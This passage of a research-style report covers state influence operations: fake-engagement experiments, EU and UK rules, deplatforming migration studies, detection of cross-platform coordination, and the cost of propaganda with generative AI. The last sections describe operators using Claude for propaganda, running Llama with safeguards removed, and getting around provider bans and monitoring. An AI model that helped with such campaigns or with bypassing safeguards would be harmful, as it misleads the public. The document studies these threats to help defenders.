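| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The study gives both figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.)

Some of the largest platforms did badly. TikTok had around 3,700 moderators for the EU alone at the time and removed 4% of the fake accounts. Bluesky, with a small fraction of that staff, removed 55%, the same share as YouTube. The seven platforms removed 50.4% on average, up from 13% in the 2024 round. Sellers also delivered fake engagement more slowly, with about 76.5% arriving within three days, compared with 96% the year before. The researchers take this as a sign that detection is improving.

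Bluesky's results are contradictory. It removed over half of the accounts that had supplied fake engagement, but all of their engagement remained. Likes and comments from deleted accounts also stayed up on VKontakte, a Russian social network, and perhaps Bluesky's counters work the same way. Bluesky let the researchers open accounts by hand without difficulty, but it immediately suspended those they created automatically. Two months into the experiment, it also removed all four accounts from which the team had been posting, for inauthentic behaviour, while X removed two of the four there. Even so, fake engagement was cheaper on Bluesky than on the other platforms.

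The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform, and after five days none had removed more than a quarter of those reported to it. Facebook removed the largest share, followed by Bluesky, while X removed 2.5%. The researchers concluded that platforms rely more on their own detection than on user reports. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers sent to it directly but left it on the others, so it evidently could remove such activity but was not routinely finding it.

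The experiment is a fairer test of enforcement than any ratio, but it covers only the cheap spam accounts that sellers of engagement run in bulk. A platform that catches these may still miss a persona that an operator has built up over months. The team tested no alt-tech platforms, Telegram channels or fediverse servers. Its method would be hard to apply to a server with 80 users, where a hundred purchased followers would stand out immediately.

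The first column doesn't rank platforms by their willingness to fight propaganda, because a platform may be strict about spam and still be an easy place to run a state campaign. VKontakte removed nearly all the purchased accounts, but the researchers also found commercial bots there spreading pro-Kremlin posts, including one that fantasised about "liberating" Alaska.

### What the law requires of small services

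Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms of any size that operate in the EU have to deal with illegal content once someone reports it. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover below €10 million are exempt from some other duties, including, according to Bradley, transparency measures, appeals for users, and giving priority to reports from approved organisations. Nearly all volunteer-run servers must be far below those limits.

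The duties most relevant to influence operations apply only to the very large platforms. These platforms have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. They also have to pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. A service with 40 million users in the EU doesn't have to do any of this, even if state campaigns use it heavily.

The UK's Online Safety Act takes a similar approach. The regulator, Ofcom, estimated in January 2025 that more than 100,000 online services were likely to be in scope. They must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, and remove it when they learn of it. "Category 1" services have the most duties, and Ofcom can consider a service's functions as well as its size when it sets the threshold for that category. In 2024 it also set up a taskforce for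 small but risky services, typically those that reach less than about 1% of the population. Critics still fear that some dangerous small services will escape the stricter categories.

Deceptive posts often fall outside both laws because they are legal. Anyone may run a fan page for Kid Rock, mock a Senate candidate or repeat a false story about Ukrainian laboratories, and in most cases may use an invented name. The UK Act lists foreign interference as a priority offence, but a post doesn't show who is paying for it, and a volunteer moderator has no way to find out.

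In practice, platforms remove deceptive content under their own rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms and conditions. Moderators on a service that bans fake identities therefore have all the authority they need to remove them. An alt-tech platform that promises to remove as little as possible can leave a network of fake personas in place without breaking its own terms or, usually, the law.

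Pressure from regulators can produce more moderation, at least for a while. After a gunman livestreamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, Ofcom negotiated with the video site BitChute under earlier British rules. BitChute tripled its moderation team, extended moderators' hours and let people without an account report videos. In April 2025 it withdrew from the UK, citing the Online Safety Act, as did Gab and the forum Kiwi Farms. British users can still reach all three through a virtual private network. Some Mastodon communities with no known illegal content problem also closed or blocked British visitors because they feared duties they could not meet. Bradley points out that rules based on size are too lenient on dangerous small services, while uniform rules drive out harmless ones.

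Enforcement in the EU had barely begun when Bradley wrote. By May 2025, three of 28 authorities responsible for the DSA had opened investigations into particular companies, and only the Commission had reached a decision. Few of the volunteers know exactly what the rules require of them. In the IFTAS survey, guidance on regulation had become the resource moderators wanted most, ahead of advice on moderation. Even regulators are unsure whom to address on federated networks. If someone streams a hate crime on one server, an order to remove the video could go to that server's administrator, the people who maintain its software, or the developers of the protocol that carries copies to other servers.

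## What happens when accounts and audiences are banned and move

When a platform enforces its rules, part of what it removes reappears elsewhere. Researchers call this migration, a term that can mean three things. Users may move to another service because the old one banned them or because they no longer like it. An operator may open new accounts to replace deleted ones. Or someone may copy posts and links to another site while the original accounts stay up. Most studies follow sincere users, often from far-right or conspiracy communities, so only some of their results apply to state campaigns.

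### Communities that left Reddit

In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a large forum for Trump supporters, from posting there. Both communities moved to their own websites, incels.co and thedonald.win. Thedonald.win later became patriots.win, where Graphika found accounts that it linked to NAEBC.

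*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared 120 days on Reddit with 120 days on the new sites, using over six million posts by about 138,000 users. For each daily count, such as the number of posts, it fitted one straight line to the days before the move and another to the days after, and measured the jump between them. It left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when many people were registering under new names.

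After r/The_Donald moved to its new site, its daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average, active users by 65% and newcomers by 30%. Posts by the Incels community fell by 73%, and its active users fell by 116% of their earlier average. The drop could exceed 100% only because the forum had been growing quickly and had far more active users than that average when Reddit banned it.

Posts per user rose after the move because casual members had dropped out, not because the people who remained were posting more. The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites and found 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move. Those from r/The_Donald posted a little over half as much.

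The most active quarter of these users cut their posting by about 75%, while the least active quarter roughly doubled theirs. Part of this change is probably chance, since people who post unusually often or rarely in one period tend to return to their usual level in the next.

### Suspended users on Gab and Gettr

Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) studied people suspended from Twitter or Reddit in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*. They started with 322,397 people who had posted on Gab between 2016 and 2018 and searched for suspended accounts with the same profile names. A classifier with 94.5% accuracy then removed matches where two different people had picked the same name. This left 3,074 Twitter users and 5,216 Reddit users.

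Suspended users who moved to Gab posted more often per day there than they had before their suspension, but to far fewer people. Those from Twitter had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. The loss was probably smaller for most of them, because the sample came from web archives and a dataset of verified accounts, which tend to cover prominent people. The researchers relied on these sources because Twitter doesn't let them keep the tweets of suspended accounts.

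Many of these users had joined Gab before they were suspended, so the suspension wasn't their reason for joining. Of the Twitter users whose dates were compared, 59% opened their Gab account after their last tweet, so about four in ten already had one. Among Reddit users, 76% joined Gab afterwards.

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) reports an even larger difference in activity on Gettr. Users whom Twitter had banned posted five times as much on Gettr as users who still had accounts on both platforms, and they were more likely to stay. This doesn't show that a ban makes someone five times as active, because the two groups are different people and those who can still use Twitter divide their time between the platforms.

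Banning a person from one platform can also reduce the attention they get elsewhere online. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found this effect for influencers, although its review of earlier work lists cases in which bans backfired.

### When Parler went offline

Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and the platform was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the market research company Nielsen, which pays panels of people to let software record the sites and apps they visit. The data therefore include people who read without posting.

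The researchers compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe platforms, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. They calculated the effect of the shutdown as

(Parler users after − Parler users before) − (other users after − other users before),

where each term is the chance that a person visited a given set of platforms on a given day. The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as the extra interest in fringe platforms after the Capitol attack. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

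| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users evidently moved to similar platforms. The matched sample included only 344 of them, so it could easily have missed a modest overall fall.

The Reddit communities shrank, whereas Parler's users were about as active on fringe platforms as before. One reason is that the Reddit study counted posts on a single replacement site, so members who moved to Telegram or only read posts counted as lost. The Parler paper makes the same criticism of earlier work. Parler's users also had several similar platforms to choose from. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) found a sustained rise in engagement with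 Gab after the large platforms banned thousands of accounts in January 2021.

### Leaving X without a ban

Recent research has mostly followed people who moved from X by choice, and it shows that few of them leave X completely. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) searched all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts for 276,431 academics who used Twitter. They found that 18% had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024. Of these, 18.6% had deleted their X account by early 2025, compared with 11.5% of those who never joined Bluesky. Those who joined were also less likely to have gone quiet on X than those who didn't. The researchers regard the second account as insurance against future changes at X.

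Announcements and sign-ups are poor evidence that users have moved from one platform to another. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) examined about 2,000 Twitter users who had joined Mastodon and found that 99% still tweeted in the following 30 days. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) tracked people who announced that they were leaving X and found that only about 20% stopped posting there. According to *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025), only about 10% of Bluesky's registered users were active on an average day in December 2024.

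A court order blocked X in Brazil on 30 August 2024. Within 30 days, about 7% of the Brazilian academics in the sample opened a Bluesky account, compared with 0.37% of the whole sample. People elsewhere who had Brazilian contacts also became more likely to join. In general, academics were about twice as likely to join within a day of a contact's move, but the effect faded within a week.

The same study found that only 53% of the academics who joined Bluesky kept the same username, so a search for identical names would have missed almost half of them. The Reddit and Gab studies of banned users both started from identical names, so they can't find anyone who took a new name to avoid recognition, as a careful operator would.

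A platform's political balance can change even when only some of its users leave. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi et al., 2026) estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to during the 2020 and 2024 US elections. X had fewer left-leaning users in 2024 than Twitter had in 2020, and Bluesky's users leaned strongly left. Together, the two platforms resembled Twitter in 2020. A campaign that wants to reach both the American left and right therefore has more reason to keep accounts on several platforms than it had in 2020.

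### Whether people who move become more hostile

The studies agree fairly well that banned users lose part of their audience, but not on how their behaviour changes.

| Who moved or stayed | Change in hostility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald, to its own site | Toxic share of posts up about 32% among users with the same name on both sites | Horta Ribeiro and colleagues |
| r/Incels, to its own site | No significant change | Horta Ribeiro and colleagues |
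| Suspended Twitter users, to Gab | About 60% slightly less toxic, 20% much more | Ali and colleagues |
| Suspended Reddit users, to Gab | More toxic | Ali and colleagues |
| People active on both Twitter and Gettr | More toxic on Twitter than on Gettr | *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* |

Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, found that toxicity increased among people who moved from Reddit to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of it. The toxic share of comments rose from 28% to 36% in a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and from 25% to 35% in one that mocked fat people. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed 13,963 users who stayed on Reddit after it closed many communities at once, and found that a minority of them also became much more toxic.

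The Gettr result is plausible because people have political opponents to insult on Twitter and few on Gettr. Rules also matter. After Parler tightened its rules, toxicity among its existing users fell, though they shared more links to questionable sources, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). People's tone therefore seems to depend partly on a platform's other users and its rules, both of which change when they move.

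The measurements are also crude. The Reddit and Gab studies both used Perspective, a Google tool that scores how likely a comment is to drive others out of a discussion. Ali and colleagues point out that a full stop in the middle of an insult can lower its score from 0.93 to 0.12. Some of the increase could therefore come from people who stopped disguising their insults once they reached a site that didn't delete them.

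Bans thus shrink the audience but may make the remaining members angrier. A rough calculation for r/The_Donald suggests that the smaller audience matters more. Posts fell by 55%, and the toxic share of posts about the forum's favourite targets rose by 42%. If both figures applied to all posts, the number of toxic posts would be 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 of what it had been, a fall of about a third. This calculation doesn't show whether a small, angry group is more dangerous than a large one, and the researchers leave that question open.

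### What carries over to state campaigns

The finding that banned users lose followers probably applies best to state campaigns. A persona that Twitter bans can't take its readers with it to Gab. The sincere users in the Gab study may have kept their names so that old followers could find them, but a state operator who does this also helps investigators find the new account.

Findings about how ordinary users' tone and activity change after a ban apply poorly to state-run personas. A suspended user may post angrily out of resentment, while a paid writer posts what the job requires. If a persona on Gab becomes busier after a ban on Twitter, the operator may have reassigned staff to it.

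Comparing behaviour before and after a ban also assumes that people moved because of it. NAEBC's operators had opened their accounts on Gab, Parler and Twitter in the same two weeks, so they were already on the other platforms. Sincere users usually have one identity and a community they would miss, whereas an operator can run many personas and lose several without that social loss. The Parler paper recommends acting against several fringe platforms at once. The same reasoning supports removing an operator's accounts from several platforms at once, provided that the platforms warn each other.

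State campaigns may gain most from migration indirectly. Banned communities that move to Gab and Parler add to the sympathetic audiences that operators such as those behind NAEBC already look for there.

### Operators who replace their accounts

Operators who lose accounts can open new ones on the same platform. In June 2020, Twitter released data on 7,340 accounts that it had removed and linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, searched for their successors. They started with 13 live accounts that resembled the removed ones and had often exchanged retweets with them. Among the accounts that followed these 13 or were followed by them, the researchers identified 7,973 that were created in 2020 and had probably joined the operation or the network around it. They judged 169 to be direct replacements for removed accounts.

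The old and new accounts overlapped briefly. Only about 1,400 of the removed accounts were still active in January 2020, and nearly all of them tweeted for the last time that month. In that month they interacted with the newer accounts 530 times. Most of these interactions were retweets, and 72 were "follow trains", posts that list accounts and ask readers to follow them. This suggests that the operators were using the old accounts' followers to build up the new ones, which would spare them some of the audience loss that sincere users suffer.

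The total of 7,973 accounts is certainly too high, because the method also collects genuine AKP supporters. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 31% of the accounts. A classifier trained on the suspended accounts labeled 1,228 of the rest as ordinary users.

Operators who use disposable accounts may be able to tolerate losing nearly all of them, whereas personas that take months to build are much harder to replace. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, found 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that repeated the same texts on X between May 2024 and March 2026. X had suspended 96.8% of them by the time the researchers checked, but the data still contained about 495 million repetitive posts. Most of the posts were non-political spam, so the case is only a parallel to state campaigns. In the large threads the researchers could observe, most reactions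 came from other accounts in the network.

### Tracing the same links across platforms

Copied content is easier to track than people are, because a web link is the same wherever someone posts it. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, used this to look for coordination before the 2024 US election. They collected election posts made that May and June by 178,379 X accounts, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

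They expanded shortened links and dropped accounts that had shared fewer than ten different ones. They also removed links that were very common or very rare. Each remaining link got a weight that depends on how few accounts shared it. In the simplest version, the weight is

w = (times the account shared the link) × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of accounts and n the number that shared the link. With 1,000 accounts, sharing a link that 100 of them posted counts for 2.3, and sharing one that only five posted counts for 5.3. Two accounts that both promote an obscure website therefore look more alike than two that both link to a popular newspaper article.

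The researchers then compared accounts in pairs. If a and b are the lists of weights for two accounts, their similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

which is 0 if they share no links and 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions. For coordination between platforms, they calculated it only for pairs on different platforms. Finally, they discarded weak connections and poorly connected accounts, raising both thresholds until only dense clusters remained.

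Most connections between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts remained mostly separate. The data contained only about 46,000 Facebook posts, against more than four million from Telegram, so connections to Facebook were easier to miss. About 1% of the Telegram channels were coordinated, but they posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated websites. Almost all of these links led to Ruptly, a video service belonging to RT. The links show that the channels promoted Russian state media, but not that Russia ran them.

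The team also looked for near-identical texts posted within a day of each other, but only within each platform, because Telegram messages and tweets differ too much in length and style. This flagged 16 Facebook accounts, all associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that presumably posts the same material on several pages. People therefore still have to judge whether the coordination that software finds is deceptive. The two methods flagged largely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook, so a study that uses only one of them will probably miss many accounts.

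*Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) used shared links to find a group on X, then followed it to other sites by hand. From 17.8 million tweets about the election, the study isolated 34 accounts whose links were unusually similar, and later added six more. Fifteen profiles contained the same sentence, with the same misspelling of "click". The accounts promoted six mock news sites, four of them with identical content, and a YouTube channel whose logo appeared on the cloned sites.

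By 1 July 2024, more than 500 X accounts had shared links to these sites, compared with the 40 known accounts, although some of the others may also have belonged to the operation. About three quarters of the original group were still active in late October. The researchers did not attribute the operation to any state. They expect that they missed part of it, because their method can't find accounts that share no links.

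Newer work tries to fill this gap by comparing the meaning and timing of posts. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) does this for Telegram channels and Reddit communities. Detectors of AI-written text are less useful here because they judge one message at a time and, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

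Matching posts by meaning and timing can also flag people who have nothing to do with an operation. Rogers and Koronska note in *Post-Truth Spaces* (2026) that real users may join a campaign because they believe it is genuine. Investigators therefore also check when the accounts and websites were set up and whether the posting follows office hours.

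## How generative AI changes the cost of a campaign

Each time operators replace a lost account or open one on another platform, they need a phone number or email address, a plausible persona, posts in the right language and tone, and eventually readers. Generative AI has made some of these nearly free but has barely changed the cost of others. The savings matter most on small platforms, which rarely have enough readers to justify paying a writer.

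### What AI makes cheaper and what it leaves

| Part of the work | Effect of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Writing posts and articles | Far cheaper |
| Translation | Far cheaper |
| Profile pictures, logos and illustrations | Nearly free |
| Adapting the tone to a platform's users | Cheaper, though mistakes still give operators away |
| Plans, contracts and other paperwork | Cheaper |
| Accounts and phone numbers | Little change |
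| Genuine followers | Little change |
| Trust built up over time | Little change |

Current models write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at very little extra cost, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how far AI models will help with state propaganda. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika report, describes a network nicknamed Falsos Amigos, very likely based in China, whose 11 websites and 16 social media accounts republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Some of its thumbnails still showed CGTN's logo. The network almost certainly used AI to save on summaries, English translations and logos.

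Generative AI also reduces the cost of paperwork. The Russian operator behind the radio campaign in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria the operators used to score the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. Three Iranian state-aligned operators had Claude write doctrine manuals and planning documents that, in Anthropic's judgement, would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. One of these operations still relied on dozens of activists to repackage material, and paid to promote it on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

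AI doesn't make phone numbers cheaper. Many platforms text a code to confirm a new account, and sellers with banks of SIM cards receive these codes for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices between July 2024 and July 2025. A code cost $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, so Telegram accounts aren't cheap despite the platform's light moderation. Prices differed even more between countries, averaging $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.

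Telegram prices also rose by an average of 12% in the month before national elections. The researchers suspect that influence operators were buying local phone numbers, because Telegram users can see which country a number comes from. They found no such rise on Facebook, where an account registered in Russia can discuss American politics without most readers noticing.

Followers and trust take longer to obtain than phone numbers. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, found in earlier work that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, but nobody can buy people who read the posts. The Social Design Agency allowed four months or more for building a following. AI can write the harmless posts for that period, but it can't shorten it.

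### The return on one more account

A simple formula combines these costs. The return on one additional account is

R = v·r·L − F − c·n·L,

where v is the value of a genuine reader to the operator, r the number of such readers a day and L the number of days the account survives. F is the cost of setting the account up, c the cost of each post and n the number of posts a day. The first term is what the readers are worth over the account's lifetime, and the other two are what the operator spends.

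The numbers in this example of the formula are invented. Each reader is worth one cent, and the account posts twice a day. Replacing human writers with AI lowers F from $100 to $5 and c from $0.50 to $0.005.

| | Large platform | Small platform |
|---|---|---|
| Readers a day (r) | 2,000 | 20 |
| Days the account survives (L) | 30 | 300 |
| Value of the readers (v·r·L) | $600 | $60 |
| Cost with human writers | $130 | $400 |
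| **Return with human writers** | **+$470** | **−$340** |
| Cost with AI | $5.30 | $8 |
| **Return with AI** | **about +$595** | **+$52** |

AI improves the return on the large platform by about a quarter, but the operator would have used that platform anyway. On the small platform, AI turns a clear loss into a small profit, because the account needs only three readers a day to break even, compared with 133 with human writers.

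If nobody reads the small account, the AI campaign loses $8 and the human one loses $400. An operator can afford to lose $8 without checking whether the account works. This helps explain why accounts with no audience keep posting, and why a Chinese programme would run hundreds of sites.

Some Russian websites appear to sit idle in this way. CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, identified 35 new ones aimed at American readers. Only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or come up on social media. The other 29 published real news rewritten by an AI model. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep such sites in reserve until they need them for a particular story.

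The results depend heavily on v, which nobody knows. At a tenth of a cent per reader, the small AI account loses $2, the large AI account still earns about $55, and the large account with human writers loses $70. States don't earn money from readers as an advertiser does, so v is the political value they place on being read. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, argue that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. If so, one reader who shares a story may be worth more than a thousand who quietly agree with it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it unsettled whether these campaigns influence public opinion at all.

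Set-up costs matter too. If opening an account and earning some trust costs $100 whether a person or AI writes the posts, the small AI account loses $43. So AI makes small platforms worthwhile mainly for accounts that need little preparation, such as those of bulk commenters and news sites filled with rewritten articles. Personas like NAEBC's fake editors, who recruited real bloggers, would still be expensive.

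### An early estimate of the savings

The hypothetical costs per post are close to the estimates in Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, drew wage figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. Staff who ran Twitter accounts wrote five or six posts an hour, while commenters at Cyber Front Z wrote 20 to 25. A post therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44. A language model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

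These wage and output figures are rough. At the height of its 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, or about two and a half each, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Either the count leaves out most of the agency's comments, or its staff spent most of their time on something other than writing.

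Musser didn't expect most operators to let a model post unsupervised. In the main version of the calculation, a person checks each draft and discards the bad ones. AI then saves money if

(h / α + i) / p < h,

where h is the cost of a post written by a person, α is how many times faster that person can check a draft than write one, i is the cost of generating the draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Suppose that h is $0.44, checking is six times as fast as writing, a draft costs one cent and three quarters of the drafts are usable. Each published post then costs (0.44 / 6 + 0.01) / 0.75, or about $0.11.

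The true values are unknown, so Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with numbers drawn from plausible ranges. On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once a quarter of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts (interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million). Content costs could fall by up to 70%, and wages would make up most of the remaining cost.

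The wages matter for small platforms. At $0.11 a post, the small account in the example loses a little over $11 instead of gaining $52, so it makes money only if hardly anyone checks the posts. This may be why so many AI-written sites publish the model's notes by mistake.

The paper covers only short text posts, and nearly all its wage data are Russian. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a larger share of drafts is probably usable now. Musser acknowledges that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts. A 70% saving on content may therefore be a much smaller saving on the whole campaign.

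### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The effect of AI on an influence operation is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know when the operation started using it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) was able to date the start of AI use at DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site had helped to launder more than a dozen invented stories, including a claim, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of its articles were filler that made it look like a real newspaper.

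Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its filler word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. After that date the wording was new, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. One article from the first day of the change included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Notes in later articles revealed parts of the prompts, in which the operators asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators also used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use.

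The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. They based this comparison on the busier part of the earlier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They also measured whether the subjects became more varied. A topic model, which sorts words that tend to occur together into topics, estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. If pᵢ is the share of topic i, the article's entropy is

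H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This measure is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the article covers more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but the wider range of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

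To test quality, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. The analysis included 880 participants. People who had read an article agreed with its main claim more than people who hadn't, whichever period it came from. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.51).

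So the site published more without a measurable loss of quality. However, survey participants read what they are given, so the study doesn't show that more people chose to visit the site. The researchers also couldn't see what the operation spent. They acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time, and extra staff or money would also have raised output.

DC Weekly also saved little on writing, because copying other people's articles had cost almost nothing. It gained text that already had the political slant and didn't match anything a search engine could find. Copied text is one of the main clues that lead investigators to a network. Musser makes the related point that comparing costs per post understates what operators gain when AI replaces copied material.

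### Two operations with no known state behind them

Small private operators can now produce on a similar scale. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was behind the network of about 70 invented news sites. According to Anthropic, the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If one writer could rewrite eight articles a day, that many would take about 1,100 working days, or nearly five people working for a year, not counting translation.

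The agency registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all from one system. It gave Claude fixed instructions on format, length and the number of links, so that software could publish the results directly. Some articles were original, and others were real news stories rewritten with a political slant. The same story could appear with opposite slants for different audiences, under the names of invented journalists.

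More than 250 fake X accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, commented on the articles. The shared system made the network easier to trace. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic suspects that one or more paying customers had an interest in the conflict involving the Democratic Republic of Congo, because 318 articles dealt with the country and mostly supported its government. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. The agency also wrote the articles to improve the sites' search rankings, so it may not have written them only for human readers.

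In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to run a network of fabricated news videos. A custom program requested text in batches, each with 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions for another model to draw. The person made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories this way. Other software turned the text into sound and video and scheduled uploads to YouTube. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and used simple language aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party or any state was involved.

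Both cases show that a few people can now produce a large amount of content, though neither is direct evidence about state campaigns. Operators still have to obtain accounts, both for posting, like the 250 commenting accounts, and with AI companies, like the 29 Claude accounts.

### Models that no company can switch off

Anthropic and OpenAI can ban users who make propaganda with their models, but a ban costs the operator little. Musser assumed that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around a ban, at an average cost of $6.84. One ban would lower the return on the small AI account in the example from $52 to about $45.

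If human writers were the only alternative and 75% of the drafts were usable, a company would have to detect about 4% of the drafts to make its model too expensive for propaganda. But most operators have a cheaper alternative. They can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer without the developer seeing what they write.

If an operator can use an open-weight model, monitoring of commercial models can add no more to the operator's costs than switching would. If the open-weight model does 90% as well as the commercial one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. For a similar case, Musser's sensitivity analysis gives $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Training an open-weight model to refuse requests is also much less effective, because people who have the model's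 files can remove the refusals.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small language models can stay in character in political arguments. Four models, each small enough to run on a powerful home computer, played eight invented political characters in 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, producing 11,520 replies. The models stayed in character well, and the character description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. But one of the four models, run separately, did all the scoring without human judges, and Olejnik didn't test whether the replies persuaded anyone. Olejnik concludes that defenders should spend less effort on restricting access to models and more on detecting campaigns, partly because characters that never waver may be easier to detect.

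CopyCop's sites now probably rewrite news with versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, has complained that Western models are poor at promoting Russian news. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, reportedly helped pay for the servers. Recorded Future counted at least 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025, some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network hadn't used before.

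Campaigns that avoid commercial AI providers can get less reliable output. Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators apparently struggled to get text in the format their software needed. In February 2025, one site published a message from the model saying that it couldn't visit external websites. Such mistakes help investigators recognise the network.

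Many operators still use commercial models, probably because they are better and need no set-up. Musser expected this because propagandists may choose the easiest tool even when another would be cheaper. Banning these operators is therefore still useful, mostly because of what the companies learn about them first. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still planning it and passes on what it finds to platforms and researchers, but nobody outside a campaign sees the drafts when its operators run their own model.

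### More posts or better ones

Operators may not publish more posts even if AI makes them almost free. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country.

The content of the posts changed more. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. They also posted more slowly, and more of them stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. Old accounts appeared in new campaigns, as one would expect if established accounts are now harder to replace than their posts. The company concludes that operators probably use AI to improve their content rather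 than to produce more of it.

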